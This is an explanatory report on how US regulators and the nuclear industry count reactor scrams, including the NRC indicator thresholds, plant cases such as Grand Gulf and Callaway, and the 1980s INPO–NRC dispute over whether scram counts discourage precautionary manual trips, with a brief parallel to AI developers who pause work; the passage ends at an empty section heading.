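# Reactor scram counts and precautionary manual trips, with the parallel for AI developers that pause

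## What is a scram, and why count them?

A scram, or reactor trip, is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Nuclear plants in the United States report every unplanned scram, and two organisations use the number to help judge how well a plant's owner runs it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is an industry body that utilities founded to evaluate their plants after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Both count fewer scrams as better performance. Since the 1980s, critics have objected that this may make operators hesitate to shut a reactor down by hand when caution calls for it.

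### What happens in a scram

A running reactor sustains a chain reaction, in which splitting uranium atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, and pushing them into the core stops the reaction. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* defines a scram as a sudden shutdown, usually by rapid insertion of these rods, started either automatically or by an operator. In a pressurized water reactor, the most common American type, the rods drop in from above. They are usually all in place within two to four seconds, according to the engineering reference article *SCRAM*.

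A scram ends the chain reaction, but the fuel stays hot, so safety then depends on the cooling systems. Radioactive fragments of the split atoms keep decaying, and in the first moments after shutdown they give off roughly 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full heat. That figure falls quickly, but water has to keep carrying heat away from the fuel for days. If the plant has lost its outside electricity supply, diesel generators on the site have to power the pumps.

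The reactor protection system automatically scrams, or trips, the reactor when its instruments show that a quantity such as neutron level, pressure or water level has passed a fixed limit. Designers give each quantity several separate measuring channels and normally require at least two to agree, so that one broken sensor does not stop the plant. Some needless trips still happen. In *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012) reviewed reports on 383 US reactor trips between January 2007 and July 2012 and identified 96 that a better-designed system or process might have prevented. Sixteen of the 96 began in the protection system itself. In eight of those, a routine test had put one channel into its tripped state and a failed component supplied the second signal.

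A manual scram is one that an operator starts. Written procedures require it in certain conditions, and in others the crew has to judge. Manual scrams are common. They made up 40 of the 96 trips that Quinn and colleagues examined. The largest source of trouble in that group was the control of feedwater, the water that returns to be boiled into steam again, which accounted for 26 trips. In 16 of the 26, operators were regulating the flow by hand or trying to. A crew in that position can see a trip coming and may start it before the instruments do.

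### Why operators trip when in doubt

A precautionary trip is a manual scram that an operator starts when in doubt, before the reactor reaches any limit that would trigger an automatic one. The industry calls the attitude behind such trips conservative decision-making.

One reason for precautionary manual trips is that the protection system responds only to the quantities it was designed to monitor. Operators may also know of a fire in a cable room, a leak a colleague has just phoned in, or two gauges that contradict each other. Another reason is that when the water level is falling, a crew that trips early has more water left to carry off the remaining heat than one that waits for the low-level limit.

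The automatic system can also fail. *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, an article from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, is named after the engineers' term for a disturbance in which the expected scram does not happen. It recounts how Stephen Hanauer, a member of the government's advisory committee on reactor safety, argued in licensing reviews in 1966 and 1967 that the instruments that trip a reactor should be separate from those that control it. With shared instruments, one fault could both upset the plant and disable the scram.

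A trip that turns out to have been unnecessary is still expensive for the owner, because it takes about two days to return the unit to service, according to Quinn and colleagues. But that expense is small compared with the cost of a damaged core.

American training material reflects this reasoning. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a course text for plant inspectors, lists conservative decision-making among the subjects of industry guidance on improving performance. It calls for plants to make risk-significant decisions by a systematic process, "especially when faced with uncertain or unexpected plant conditions". The shift manager, the senior licensed operator on duty, is responsible for this at all hours, including nights and holidays. The slides for a related NRC course, *Conduct of Operations*, teach a technique called "Stop When Unsure", in which a worker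 pauses and gets help when a task produces an unexpected response. The technique applies to every kind of job, and for a crew that is unsure about the state of the reactor, stopping means tripping it.

Crews do not always shut a reactor down manually when procedures call for it. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Grand Gulf* describes an event at a Mississippi plant where faults in the turbine's control system moved the steam valves without any command. Similar movements had occurred eight times in the previous three years, and operators had written them up, but no one had found the cause. This time reactor power swung up and down by more than 10 percent. Training and procedures called for a manual shutdown at that point, but the operators did not perform one. The protection system eventually tripped the reactor, and the event damaged no fuel.

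### Why fewer scrams can mean a safer plant

Most scrams follow a disturbance, such as a pump stopping, a valve sticking or the electrical grid ceasing to take the plant's power. Risk analysts call such a disturbance an initiating event, because serious accidents begin with one and then need further failures to develop. The yearly risk of core damage from one kind of event is roughly the number of such events per year multiplied by the chance that the safety systems fail to cope with any one of them. If that chance were one in a million per trip (an invented figure), a plant that trips five times a year would run a yearly risk of five in a million from this source, five times that of a plant that trips once. Each trip also wears pipes, valves and turbines by abruptly changing their temperature and pressure.

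The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) says the agency counts scrams because their rate indicates how often initiating events occur. The agency's analysts used computer models of accident risk at a range of plants, varying the inputs that correspond to each indicator and observing how much the expected frequency of core damage changed. They used the results to set the upper thresholds for the scram rate.

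The scram count was less useful as a sign of how well a plant is run in general. Before the present system began, NRC staff compared its proposed indicators with the agency's earlier assessments of 17 reactors, which ranged from superior performers to those on its watch list. Together, the indicators generally distinguished the best reactors from the worst. The two that matched the assessments most closely were unplanned power changes and safety system failures, not scrams.

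In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, makes the broader claim that a well-run plant is a safe plant. It cites NRC risk models in which risk at representative plants fell by a factor of three to seven. The models combine fewer disturbances with more reliable safety equipment, so the fall in scrams explains only part of that reduction.

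The same arithmetic applies to precautionary trips. A manual scram from full power relies on the same cooling systems as an automatic one, so it also carries a small risk. A crew that trips the reactor when in doubt accepts that risk to avoid a larger one. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that something is badly wrong, and that delay would then add one chance in a thousand of core damage. Waiting carries a risk of one in a hundred thousand, ten times the hypothetical one-in-a-million risk of the trip.

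### Why fewer can also mean a less safe plant

Two plants can both report a year without a scram even though one had a more dangerous year than the other. Suppose that at the first plant, the pumps and valves worked and the operators had no reason to trip the reactor. At the second, a feedwater valve malfunctioned three times, and each time the operators kept the reactor running when they should have shut it down, and were lucky to avoid an accident.

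A scram count can't be used to tell whether operators withheld a manual trip, because it includes only trips that happened. At Grand Gulf, operators didn't trip the reactor manually when they should have, and it later tripped automatically. A count of all scrams records one, the same as if the operators had acted on time.

Technicians, like operators, can prevent a needed scram. In a September 1989 letter to the NRC, INPO's president, Zack Pate, pointed out that technicians who regard every scram as a black mark may adjust or calibrate instruments less cautiously, so that the automatic trip comes later or not at all. He called it "a delicate matter" to remove unnecessary scrams without ever removing a necessary one. The letter, which the NRC filed with Taylor's *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* (1989), was part of a long dispute between INPO and the NRC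 over who should use indicators such as scram counts, and how.

A scram count thus reflects both how often a plant gets into trouble and how ready its staff are to stop the reactor when they suspect trouble. Rewarding a low count rewards a plant for having less trouble, which improves safety, but also for being less willing to stop, which harms it. The same problem could arise wherever outsiders score an organisation on its stoppages. AI developers may be one case, since they can suspend a training run or delay a release either because of a fault or as a precaution.

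### How the counting began

The idea of scoring plants by numbers grew out of the Three Mile Island accident. In May 1980, Pat Haggerty, who had served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, spoke at INPO's first workshop for utility chief executives. He told them not to be satisfied without an "adequate, quantitative measure of the status and progress" of the industry and of each company in it. INPO began work on indicators that year. By 1983 most utilities were tracking indicators of their own choosing, and in early 1984 Dennis Wilkinson, INPO's first president, wrote to the industry about reducing unnecessary scrams.

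In 1985 INPO and the utilities agreed on a common set of indicators, and the utilities began setting 1990 goals for each reactor. One indicator was the number of unplanned automatic scrams while the reactor was critical (sustaining a chain reaction). INPO left out manual scrams and published no figures for them, so that operators would have no reason to worry about starting one.

Inconsistent counting rules had already caused confusion. In May 1984 a trade newsletter reported NRC figures showing that scrams had risen from an average of 5.5 per plant in 1980–82 to 6.5 in 1983, but INPO's own study showed a fall. INPO checked the data and concluded that the earlier average covered only automatic scrams, while the 1983 figure came from daily telephone reports that also included manual trips, scrams during start-up tests and other actuations of the protection system. With those events removed,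 the figures showed a decline.

In 1986 the NRC set up a task group on indicators, which considered 17 candidates and kept eight for a trial. The commissioners approved a permanent programme on 7 November, two days after INPO had asked them not to adopt one for regulatory use. NEI notes that the programme's measures included automatic scrams while the reactor was critical.

By then the numbers were already falling. Unplanned automatic scrams per reactor fell by a factor of 3.5 between 1980 and 1988, according to the INPO letter in Taylor, and in August 1988 INPO was projecting 2.3 per reactor for that year. NEI gives a median of 7.3 unplanned automatic scrams in 1980 and zero in 2000, so at least half the reactors had none in 2000.

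Much of the early fall in scrams had ordinary engineering causes. A 1985 conference paper, *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants*, reports design changes made mainly to improve the reliability of feedwater, turbine-generator and electrical systems. Another from the same year, *Scram reduction as a means of availability improvement*, concentrated on trips that start in the feedwater and condensate systems. As its title suggests, the motive was commercial, because a reactor that does not trip goes on selling electricity. Owners of boiling water reactors, one of the two American types, had a joint committee for sharing experience of scram reduction. *Reducing boiling water reactor scram frequency* (1989) reports that in 1986 they widened its work to include studies of system design and workshops on maintenance. INPO estimated in 1988 that fewer automatic scrams, together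 with better thermal performance and less radioactive waste, were saving the industry $900 million a year.

Repairs of this kind remove the disturbance as well as the scram, so they are good evidence that much of the improvement was real. They do not show whether operators also became slower to trip reactors by hand, because the factor of 3.5 covers only automatic scrams. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) confirms that the NRC's current indicator counts every unplanned scram, manual or automatic, and that each one leads to at least a follow-up inspection.

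## How does the US indicator work, and what does one more scram cost a plant?

The NRC has used its current scram indicator since 2000, when it revised how it inspects and assesses reactors. Each quarter, a reactor's owner reports its scrams and running hours. The NRC calculates a rate from these figures, compares it with three thresholds and gives the plant a colour, which helps determine how much extra inspection it receives. One more scram changes nothing in this system for most plants in most years, but it can bring a year or more of added scrutiny to a plant close to a threshold.

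### What the formula counts

The counting rules are in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), which the industry first drew up together with NRC staff. The formula is:

rate = (unplanned scrams while critical, last four quarters × 7,000) ÷ (critical hours, last four quarters)

A reactor available about 80 percent of the time is critical, or running, for about 7,000 hours a year, so the indicator roughly equals the number of scrams in a year of operation.

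The indicator counts manual and automatic scrams equally. A scram is unplanned unless the plant intended it as part of a test or a planned operation. The total includes trips from equipment failures, false signals and human error, as well as those operators start because an alarm or emergency procedure requires it. Precautionary trips have no separate category, so if a crew trips a reactor at full power because two gauges disagree, the plant reports one scram, whatever engineers find afterwards.

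A plant may leave out of its count a shutdown it makes ahead of a tornado or because a range fire threatens its power lines. It may also leave out a manual scram at 35 percent power or below that completes a planned shutdown under normal operating procedures.

The 35 percent rule matters to a crew dealing with a slowly developing fault. Tripping from full power adds one to the plant's scram count. If the crew instead lowers power gradually under normal procedures and trips at the end, the count doesn't change, and the plant reports at most an unplanned power change, which has a more lenient threshold. The gradual route is often better because it puts less stress on pipes and turbines, but it also keeps the reactor running longer while something may be wrong.

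### Where the thresholds lie

The table shows the four bands and how many scrams would put a plant in each if its reactor ran for 8,500 hours, or about 97 percent of the year.

| Band | Rate | Basis for the lower limit | Scrams at 8,500 critical hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3.0 or less | none | 0 to 3 |
| White | above 3.0 | outliers among plants | 4 to 7 |
| Yellow | above 6.0 | risk models: one extra core-damage event per 100,000 reactor-years | 8 to 30 |
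| Red | above 25.0 | risk models: one extra core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years | 31 or more |

To set the White threshold, analysts looked at each plant's highest recorded rate and chose a round number that left about 95 percent of plants in Green. The NRC explains that if they had used the average plus two standard deviations instead, a few very poor performers might have raised the threshold too much. The analysts also checked the threshold against their risk models, in which a plant running right at the threshold had less than one extra core-damage event per 100,000 reactor-years.

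White therefore means that a plant is unusual but the NRC still considers its performance acceptable. At 8,500 critical hours, three scrams give a rate of 2.47 and four give 3.29, so the fourth turns the plant White. Only the fourth has regulatory consequences, although it adds no more risk than the third.

Each scram also stays in the calculation for four quarters, so a plant with three recent scrams will turn White if it has another before the oldest drops out.

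### Why a long outage makes each scram weigh more

The formula divides by critical hours, so a scram raises the rate more at a plant that has been shut down for much of the year. One scram adds 0.82 to the rate at 8,500 critical hours and 1.4 at 5,000. Four scrams always turn a plant White, since even a leap year has only 8,784 hours. Three scrams turn it White only if the reactor ran for less than about 7,000 hours, and two only if it ran for less than about 4,670.

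Grand Gulf, the Mississippi plant where operators once failed to trip the reactor by hand during power swings, had three scrams in 2018 and three in 2019. *GGNS Turbine Controls Upgrade Scrams One-Time Exemption* (2020), a request to the NRC from the plant's operator, Entergy, lists 6,057.5 critical hours for 2018 and 8,220 for 2019. That gives rates of 3.5 and 2.6 scrams per 7,000 critical hours. The plant was rated White for 2018 and Green for 2019 because the reactor ran for fewer hours in 2018.

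On 12 December 2018, operators at Grand Gulf noticed an unexpected rise in power while the reactor was at full power and decided to shut it down as a precaution, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Special Inspection Initiated at Grand Gulf Nuclear Power Plant*. Some equipment problems followed, and the NRC sent two inspectors for about a week. If the operators used a manual scram, it was one of the plant's three scrams that year. Without it, the rate would have been 2.3 and the plant would have ended the year Green.

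Callaway, a single-reactor plant in Missouri, turned White in the same way. Dalton (2022), in *NRC Reactor Assessments Show All But Two Units In Top Performance Category*, reports that it had three unplanned scrams between the second and fourth quarters of 2020 and fewer critical hours than normal. If the reactor had run for 8,500 hours, three scrams would have left it Green. According to an NRC notice, the plant had been shut down for maintenance since 24 December 2020, so it could add no critical hours until it restarted.

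If a reactor has run for fewer than 2,400 hours in the last four quarters, the NRC displays "N/A" instead of a rate, although the plant still reports its scrams. At exactly 2,400 hours, one scram gives a rate of 2.9, just below the White threshold, so a single scram can't turn a plant White, however long its outage.

### What happens when a plant turns White

The NRC combines the indicators with its inspection findings, which use the same colours, and places each reactor in one of five columns in a table called the action matrix. Reactors in Column 1 receive routine oversight, but even they undergo thousands of hours of inspection a year, according to an NRC official quoted by GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. One White indicator moves a reactor to Column 2. In the assessment for 2021, 91 of the 93 operating US reactors were in Column 1. The other two were Callaway and Davis-Besse, an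 Ohio plant with an adverse finding from a cybersecurity inspection.

A reactor in Column 2 receives a supplemental inspection. The owner first has to work out why the scrams happened, plan its corrections and tell the NRC that it is ready. Inspectors then check that the owner has found the underlying causes, has looked for the same weakness elsewhere in the plant and is making lasting corrections. The NRC's *Annual Assessment Letter for Callaway Plant* (2022) shows how long this can take. Callaway's indicator turned White in the fourth quarter of 2020, and its owner, Ameren Missouri, declared itself ready on 3 January 2022. The NRC scheduled the inspection for one week that March, more than a year after the plant entered Column 2.

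The NRC also posts the indicators on its public website, and a plant that crosses a threshold has to add a short explanation that the general public can understand. In July 2021, the agency held an online public meeting about Callaway. *Summary of Public Webinar with Ameren Missouri* (O'Keefe, 2021) records 44 participants, including representatives of the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities. NRC staff told them that Callaway, which had entered Column 2 solely because of its scram rate, had operated safely in 2020 and that every inspection finding had been Green.

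Owners resist White results. Govan (2021), in *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Monthly Public Meeting*, describes an NRC review of how often they contest inspection findings that may turn out White. Until 2015, two White findings in one broad area of performance would move a plant to Column 3. The NRC raised that number to three that year, and the industry had suggested that owners would then object less. Industry representatives told the 2021 meeting that owners still had reason to challenge such findings. The review covered inspection findings, but a White indicator moves a plant into Column 2 just as a White finding does.

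### Industry scores and executive pay

The industry's own measures do not necessarily count manual trips as the NRC does. INPO's original indicator excluded manual scrams. Nuclear Engineering International's *A limit to improvement?*, an older trade magazine article, also gives industry figures for automatic scrams only, per 7,000 critical hours. On such a measure, a precautionary manual trip does not count against a plant, and it may improve the plant's score by preventing an automatic scram.

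The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) includes a plant performance index from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international counterpart of INPO. The effect of such an index on a manual trip depends on which scrams, if any, it includes.

The effect on executives' bonuses also depends on each company's pay plan. A manual trip would lower a bonus tied to the NRC's rate but not one tied to automatic scrams. A bonus for electricity output would discourage any shutdown, even if the plan had no measure for scrams.

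### Unplanned power changes and the 72-hour rule

Operators can often deal with a fault by reducing power without shutting the reactor down. A companion NRC indicator counts unplanned power changes of more than 20 percent of full power per 7,000 critical hours. The indicator turns White above 6.0. It has no Yellow or Red band because it does not measure risk directly. The NRC set the threshold at one standard deviation above the industry average, using data from mid-1995 to mid-1997, and lowered it from 8 to 6 in March 2000 after reviewing newer figures.

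A power reduction counts as unplanned if the plant starts it less than 72 hours after discovering the problem that required it. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, 72 hours is the typical time needed to assess a fault and prepare and approve the repair paperwork. Under the guideline, the deciding factor is the elapsed time, "not the extent of the planning". If a crew finds a leaking valve at eight on Monday morning, a reduction on Wednesday counts even with a complete repair plan, while one started after eight on Thursday morning does not, even if the plan is worse.

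The rule therefore does reward delay when a fault allows the crew to choose. Several things limit how much a plant can gain by waiting:

- The reactor's operating licence sets deadlines for repairing certain equipment or shutting down, and the indicator does not change them.
- If the fault suddenly gets worse and the crew has to respond quickly, the reduction counts after all.
- If the fault ends in an unplanned scram, the plant reports a scram, and the White threshold for scrams is half as high.
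- The plant has to keep logs or similar records showing when it discovered the fault and when it began to reduce power.

Waiting brings almost no benefit to a plant with one or two unplanned reductions a year, but it helps a plant near the threshold more. E&E News' *Downtime at 'aging' Grand Gulf attracts increased scrutiny* reports that Grand Gulf turned White on this indicator in 2018 after five unplanned reductions in four quarters. One fewer might have kept the plant Green. Five reductions put the rate above 6.0 only if the reactor ran for less than about 5,830 hours, so long outages had again raised the rate.

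The rules also exclude power reductions made ahead of hurricanes or at the grid dispatcher's request. These exceptions protect some kinds of caution, but only when the threat comes from outside the plant. If a crew promptly reduces power because it doubts its own equipment, the reduction still counts.

### Disputes over single events

An owner that disagrees with NRC inspectors about whether an event counts can submit a formal question to a joint group of NRC and industry staff. The group's approved answers become part of the counting rules.

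Many of these questions concern a single event. An NRC list covering 2013 to 2023 includes requests from Turkey Point in Florida, Columbia in Washington State, Arkansas Nuclear One and Grand Gulf for exemptions involving scrams. Turkey Point's request concerned the threshold between Green and White. Owners have also questioned single power changes. The NRC's *draft faqs* (2008) lists one involving a raccoon that got into equipment at Grand Gulf, and another NRC log from that year lists one involving a run of small fish at Browns Ferry in Alabama.

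At least one owner, the New Jersey utility PSEG, argued that a cautious trip should not count. In the NRC's *Archived FAQs* (2007), PSEG described a control rod that dropped into a reactor's core and stopped the chain reaction. Procedures then required the operators to insert all the other rods, and PSEG called tripping the reactor "a conservative method to insert the rods". The rules contain no general exception for caution, and PSEG based its argument on the rule that only scrams of a critical reactor count.

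A single scram can matter enough that Entergy asked the NRC in December 2020 to count two scrams at its Grand Gulf plant as one. The plant had five scrams that year. It had replaced its turbine controls that spring for $160 million, and faults in the new equipment caused the two scrams, on 25 May and 8 August. Entergy argued that both resulted from the same contractor's failure to check its design assumptions. It also argued that a 93-day outage, up to 33 days of it due to the pandemic, had left the reactor with so few critical hours that the scram rate might give a false alarm.

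The NRC's regional office disagreed, because different parts had failed in the two events and each had disturbed the plant independently. After the May scram, Entergy had reviewed the rest of the project and concluded that nothing else needed fixing, so counting the events as one could hide the weakness of that review. The office noted that Grand Gulf had scrammed 15 times since 2016, while the industry average was about 0.5 per reactor, evidently per year. It added that equipment trouble, not the pandemic, had caused most of the outage delay.

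The regional office had the better case. The indicator is meant to show how often something upsets a reactor, and two separate faults had upset Grand Gulf's about eleven weeks apart. The plant's critical hours in 2020, an estimated 5,528.6, were low but not exceptional, since it had run for only 4,602.4 in 2016.

With those hours, five scrams give a rate of 6.3, which is Yellow, and four give 5.1, which is White. The plant's column in the action matrix therefore depended on the request. In February 2021 the NRC ruled that both scrams counted, as Govan records, and Grand Gulf moved to Column 3, for degraded performance.

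Column 3 brings a larger inspection, which also examines whether the plant's safety culture contributed to the problem. The NRC's *Grand Gulf Nuclear Station* (2021) lists a team of ten, including two observers, for an inspection that ran from 23 August to 17 September. The inspectors found that Entergy's corrections after earlier turbine-control scrams had not worked, and that four of the five scrams in 2020 were related to the same system, so the Yellow rating reflected a real, persistent problem. The scram rate returned to Green in the third quarter of 2021, but the plant stayed in Column 3 until the NRC closed the matter on 18 November.

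On 8 August, the operators manually scrammed the reactor after a valve controlling steam to the turbine began to oscillate. If they had kept it running and the oscillation had died away without an automatic scram, Grand Gulf would have reported four scrams for the year and been White instead of Yellow.

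## Who warned that counting scrams could endanger safety, and what did the regulator answer?

The warning that scram counts could make operators hesitate came mainly from INPO, the industry's evaluation body. Its president, Zack Pate, and one of his vice presidents raised it with the NRC in five letters between 1985 and 1989. NRC staff replied in October 1989 that they saw no widespread misuse of indicators, but promised clearer guidance. In 1991 the NRC itself warned state utility commissions that paying owners for performance could lead them to keep a reactor running when it should be shut down.

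### INPO's letters, 1985 to 1989

The NRC and INPO had already clashed in 1984 over how to count scrams. In its answer to Pate's complaint, the NRC put automatic trips from operating power at 4.3 per plant in 1983, about the same as INPO's count.

Pate raised a safety concern in a letter of 10 July 1985 to William Dircks, the NRC's executive director for operations. He wrote that INPO was beginning to see the agency press utilities to reduce scrams. He did not mind senior officials encouraging progress in general terms, across a wide range of measures. But he thought a regulatory programme aimed at scrams, forced outages or availability could lead someone at a plant to make a wrong decision. He wrote that no operator should have to worry about starting a scram he believes is needed.

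In November 1986, as the commissioners prepared to vote on a permanent indicator programme, Pate wrote to their chairman, Lando Zech. He argued that experience showed that whatever the NRC focused on strongly influenced the behaviour of the companies it licensed to run reactors. He warned that if the agency formally used indicators, utilities would start managing the indicators instead of the plant.

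The commissioners went ahead, and in May 1987 Zech said at a public briefing that the NRC could use indicators to trigger inspections. Pate wrote to him the next day, asking the agency not to track the measures the industry was already using. In August 1988 Terence Sullivan, an INPO vice president, objected to a draft NRC report on scram reduction because it concentrated on a single indicator and included manual scrams. He wrote that trying to drive the number to zero would send plant staff the wrong message.

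The NRC had made one concession by then. Its commissioners had asked for more emphasis on careful use of indicators by senior managers only, and in February 1988 the agency issued Announcement No. 30, which told its employees how to use the indicators. INPO considered the guidance too weak, partly because it did not single out scrams and forced outages as measures likely to put pressure on plant staff.

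Pate set out his case most fully on 8 September 1989, in a letter to James Taylor, then the NRC's acting executive director. It has four steps:

1. The NRC draws attention to scram counts in its reports, plant visits and public statements, and utilities respond to whatever the NRC watches.
2. Over time, plant staff come to see any scram as a sign of poor performance, even one that the situation called for.
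3. An operator then hesitates to start a scram that he believes is warranted, or a technician adjusts or calibrates an instrument less cautiously.
4. Eventually, at one of more than a hundred reactors, a needed scram does not happen, and the core may suffer damage.

The argument does not depend on hesitation being common, since one lost scram in the whole industry could be enough. But pressure to avoid scrams does not always lead to harm. Managers can shield their operators from outside pressure, although Pate complained that the NRC's attention bypassed their attempts to do so. If an operator waits too long, the automatic system will usually still trip the reactor. The technician's adjustment is more dangerous in this respect, because it weakens that automatic system.

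### The evidence behind the warning

Pate's evidence was strongest for the first step. INPO reviewed 61 recent reports from the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP), the NRC's periodic graded assessment of each plant. NRC staff mentioned unplanned automatic scrams in 37 of them. In a March 1989 report, they asked for more management attention to reducing trips. In one from August 1989, they noted that a two-reactor plant had tripped 16 times, up from seven in the previous period, and judged its efforts to reduce trips ineffective.

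INPO had also heard that scrams could affect how much a plant was inspected. In February 1986 a utility's chief executive reported a meeting with the head of an NRC regional office, who was tracking plants on fourteen criteria. The office was reducing inspections at certain plants and would not add more unless personnel errors or scrams increased, which gave those plants a direct reason to avoid scrams.

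These examples show that the NRC cared about scram counts and that utilities knew it, but not what operators did as a result. Some of the quoted passages even suggest safer ways to lower the count. In a June 1989 report, for instance, NRC staff recalled an earlier conclusion that a plant could reduce its trips further by controlling procedures better and paying more attention to detail.

Pate had little evidence for the later steps of his argument. He wrote that operators had been slow to trip reactors by hand in several events since early 1988, but he conceded that the delays could not "be directly attributed to NRC pressure". He added that the agency had emphasised scram trends at most of the plants concerned. This is weak support, because NRC staff had mentioned scrams in about 61 percent of the reports INPO reviewed, so one would expect such remarks at most plants in almost any group,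 however quickly their operators acted.

Pate also compared reactor operators with pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires certain equipment to work before an aircraft departs but otherwise leaves the decision to the airline and the pilot in command. He argued that it was as unwise for the NRC to press a plant to avoid a scram as for the FAA to press a pilot to "go". He quoted Jerome Lederer, a former NASA safety director who had advised INPO and who objected to making airlines report late flights. Lederer blamed the deaths of many US air mail pilots on pressure from the post office, which had to prove to Congress that the service was reliable.

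The comparison supports leaving the decision to the person on the spot, who often knows things the regulator does not. It fits scrams less well because a cancelled flight endangers nobody, while every scram from power carries a small risk. The NRC therefore had a safety reason for wanting fewer scrams. Lederer's example is closer to a target for electricity output, which Pate's letter also criticised.

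### The maintenance backlog

The best evidence in the correspondence that a measure had changed behaviour concerned maintenance backlogs. Workers who find a defect submit a work request, and the backlog is the number of jobs still waiting. According to Pate, one of the NRC's regional offices had pressed a station to reduce its backlog, and the staff became reluctant to submit requests for defects they found. An INPO team evaluating the station found that an exceptionally large share of the defects it saw were missing from the work order system.

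A station can reduce its backlog this way without repairing anything, and it may end up in worse condition because nobody schedules repairs for defects that are not on the list. INPO could detect the problem because its team had inspected the equipment as well as the records. No such check exists for scrams, because an inspector can't walk through a plant and find the trips that operators decided against.

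The NRC did not dispute the account, although it called the plant's reaction inappropriate. Its staff had considered the backlog as a possible indicator, recognised the danger and decided against using it to monitor the industry. They had also independently found that plants were manipulating such maintenance measures, especially where someone had set goals and compared plants. The industry was testing these measures under INPO's coordination, so the regulator was not the only source of pressure. Pate acknowledged in his letter that most of the measures were easy to manipulate, particularly in comparisons among plants.

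The two sides therefore agreed that plant staff would sometimes improve a number without improving the plant. How far this applies to scrams is less certain. A maintenance worker who doesn't submit a form takes no immediate risk, and probably nobody notices. An operator who withholds a scram has to keep a troubled reactor running in front of colleagues, and if the trouble gets worse, the automatic trip will count anyway. Pate's technician is more like the maintenance worker, because a slightly less cautious calibration is also easy to miss and has no immediate consequence.

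The NRC also planned to build a maintenance indicator from the equipment failures that utilities reported voluntarily to a database managed by INPO. Pate warned that this would penalise the most conscientious reporters, and he feared it would discourage honest reporting. The NRC promised to proceed cautiously, but added that if its access to the data came into question, it would have to reconsider whether to make such reporting compulsory.

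### The NRC's reply

Pate closed his letter with six requests. He asked the NRC to stop emphasising scrams and to stop tracking and publishing manual ones. He also asked it to end its work on maintenance indicators, adopt the industry's new international set of ten indicators and remove every reference to indicators from its plant assessments.

The staff drafted a reply, and on 13 October Taylor told the commissioners that INPO's examples were "not indicative of widespread misuse" of indicators. The staff revised the draft after the commissioners commented, and the NRC (1989) sent its answer on 27 October. The NRC said it knew of no case in which a plant had acted unsafely or broken a rule because of the agency's indicators. If INPO knew of one, the NRC said, it should tell the plant's senior managers and the NRC at once. The NRC also said utility managers were responsible for keeping undue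 pressure off their staff, whether the pressure came from the NRC's indicators or INPO's.

The agency agreed to revise Announcement No. 30 and to consider changing its assessment procedures. It acknowledged that, in isolated cases, its employees' remarks had given the impression that it judged a plant by its raw scram count. But it would not stop mentioning scrams in its assessments, since nobody could discuss a plant's operating experience without using the word.

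The NRC accepted the core of Pate's argument as it applied to manual scrams. It had left manual scrams out of its indicator programme "in order not to create a hesitancy to scram" among operators. But it still collected and analysed reports of them, because a manual scram can reveal a serious fault.

The NRC's example was Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey. On 25 February 1983, operators tripped the reactor by hand during start-up because the water level in a steam generator was low. Investigators found that the automatic system had failed to trip it, and that the same thing had happened three days earlier. That time, another manual scram had hidden the failure, and the plant had not reviewed the event thoroughly enough to notice. No commercial pressurized water reactor in the United States had failed to scram automatically when it should have before these failures. If the NRC had ignored manual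 scrams, as Pate wanted, it would have been less likely to learn of such failures.

Another reason the NRC kept watching was that a plant can lower a count that includes only automatic scrams by tripping the reactor manually just before the automatic system would. The agency had seen one possible instance of this. It also used reports of manual scrams to look for operators who had tripped the reactor too late, so an operator who delayed to protect the plant's record risked criticism for the delay.

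The reply also criticised the industry's own enthusiasm for reducing scrams. The journal of the industry's training academy had recently run a cover article, "Stopping Scrams", about a plant whose scram reduction programme had won a 1989 award from the American Nuclear Society. Operators who read it would have learned from their own industry that fewer scrams meant a better plant.

The NRC's statement that it knew of no unsafe act is weak evidence that none had occurred. An operator who delays a trip without causing an accident may leave nothing to report, and a technician who made an incautious adjustment has good reason not to tell the regulator. Still, Pate was the one making the accusation, and he had not identified a single scram that the NRC's counting had prevented. Neither organisation offered a comparison that would have tested his claim, such as how quickly operators tripped reactors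 at plants under more and less pressure to reduce scrams.

### INPO's interest in keeping control

INPO had its own reasons for wanting the NRC to leave indicators alone. In a second letter to Zech in May 1987, Pate wrote that if the agency moved into an area where INPO was already active, utilities would respond less readily to INPO's future initiatives. In 1986, INPO had offered the NRC data on individual plants on the understanding that the agency would not turn them into regulatory tools. Late that year, Pate also urged the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body for nuclear energy, not to adopt an assessment process based on indicators. Several of his 1989 requests, such as asking the NRC to use the industry's set of indicators, would have strengthened INPO's position even if scram counts had no effect on operators.

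INPO was also encouraging utilities to reduce scrams. On 11 July 1985, the day after Pate sent his first warning to Dircks, INPO's board approved a plan for utilities to set long-term goals on several indicators, including automatic scrams. INPO said such figures were meant partly to encourage healthy competition between plants.

Pate answered that INPO used the numbers differently. It discussed them mainly with senior executives, let each utility choose its own goals and judged plants mostly through visits by experienced teams. It also counted only automatic scrams. The NRC can fine a company or order a reactor to shut down, so its attention probably puts more pressure on a plant. But an executive who has accepted a goal may pass the pressure down to the control room, and the trouble with maintenance measures suggests that comparisons within the industry could distort behaviour too.

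INPO's interest in protecting its role does not make the warning wrong. The NRC, which had no such interest, was concerned enough about operators hesitating that it left manual scrams out of its own programme. INPO's interest matters more in judging the remedy. Pate's argument is a reason to be careful about what anyone counts and how they use the result. It is a much weaker reason to think that a scram count is harmless when the industry uses it but dangerous when the regulator does.

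### The 1991 warning to state commissions

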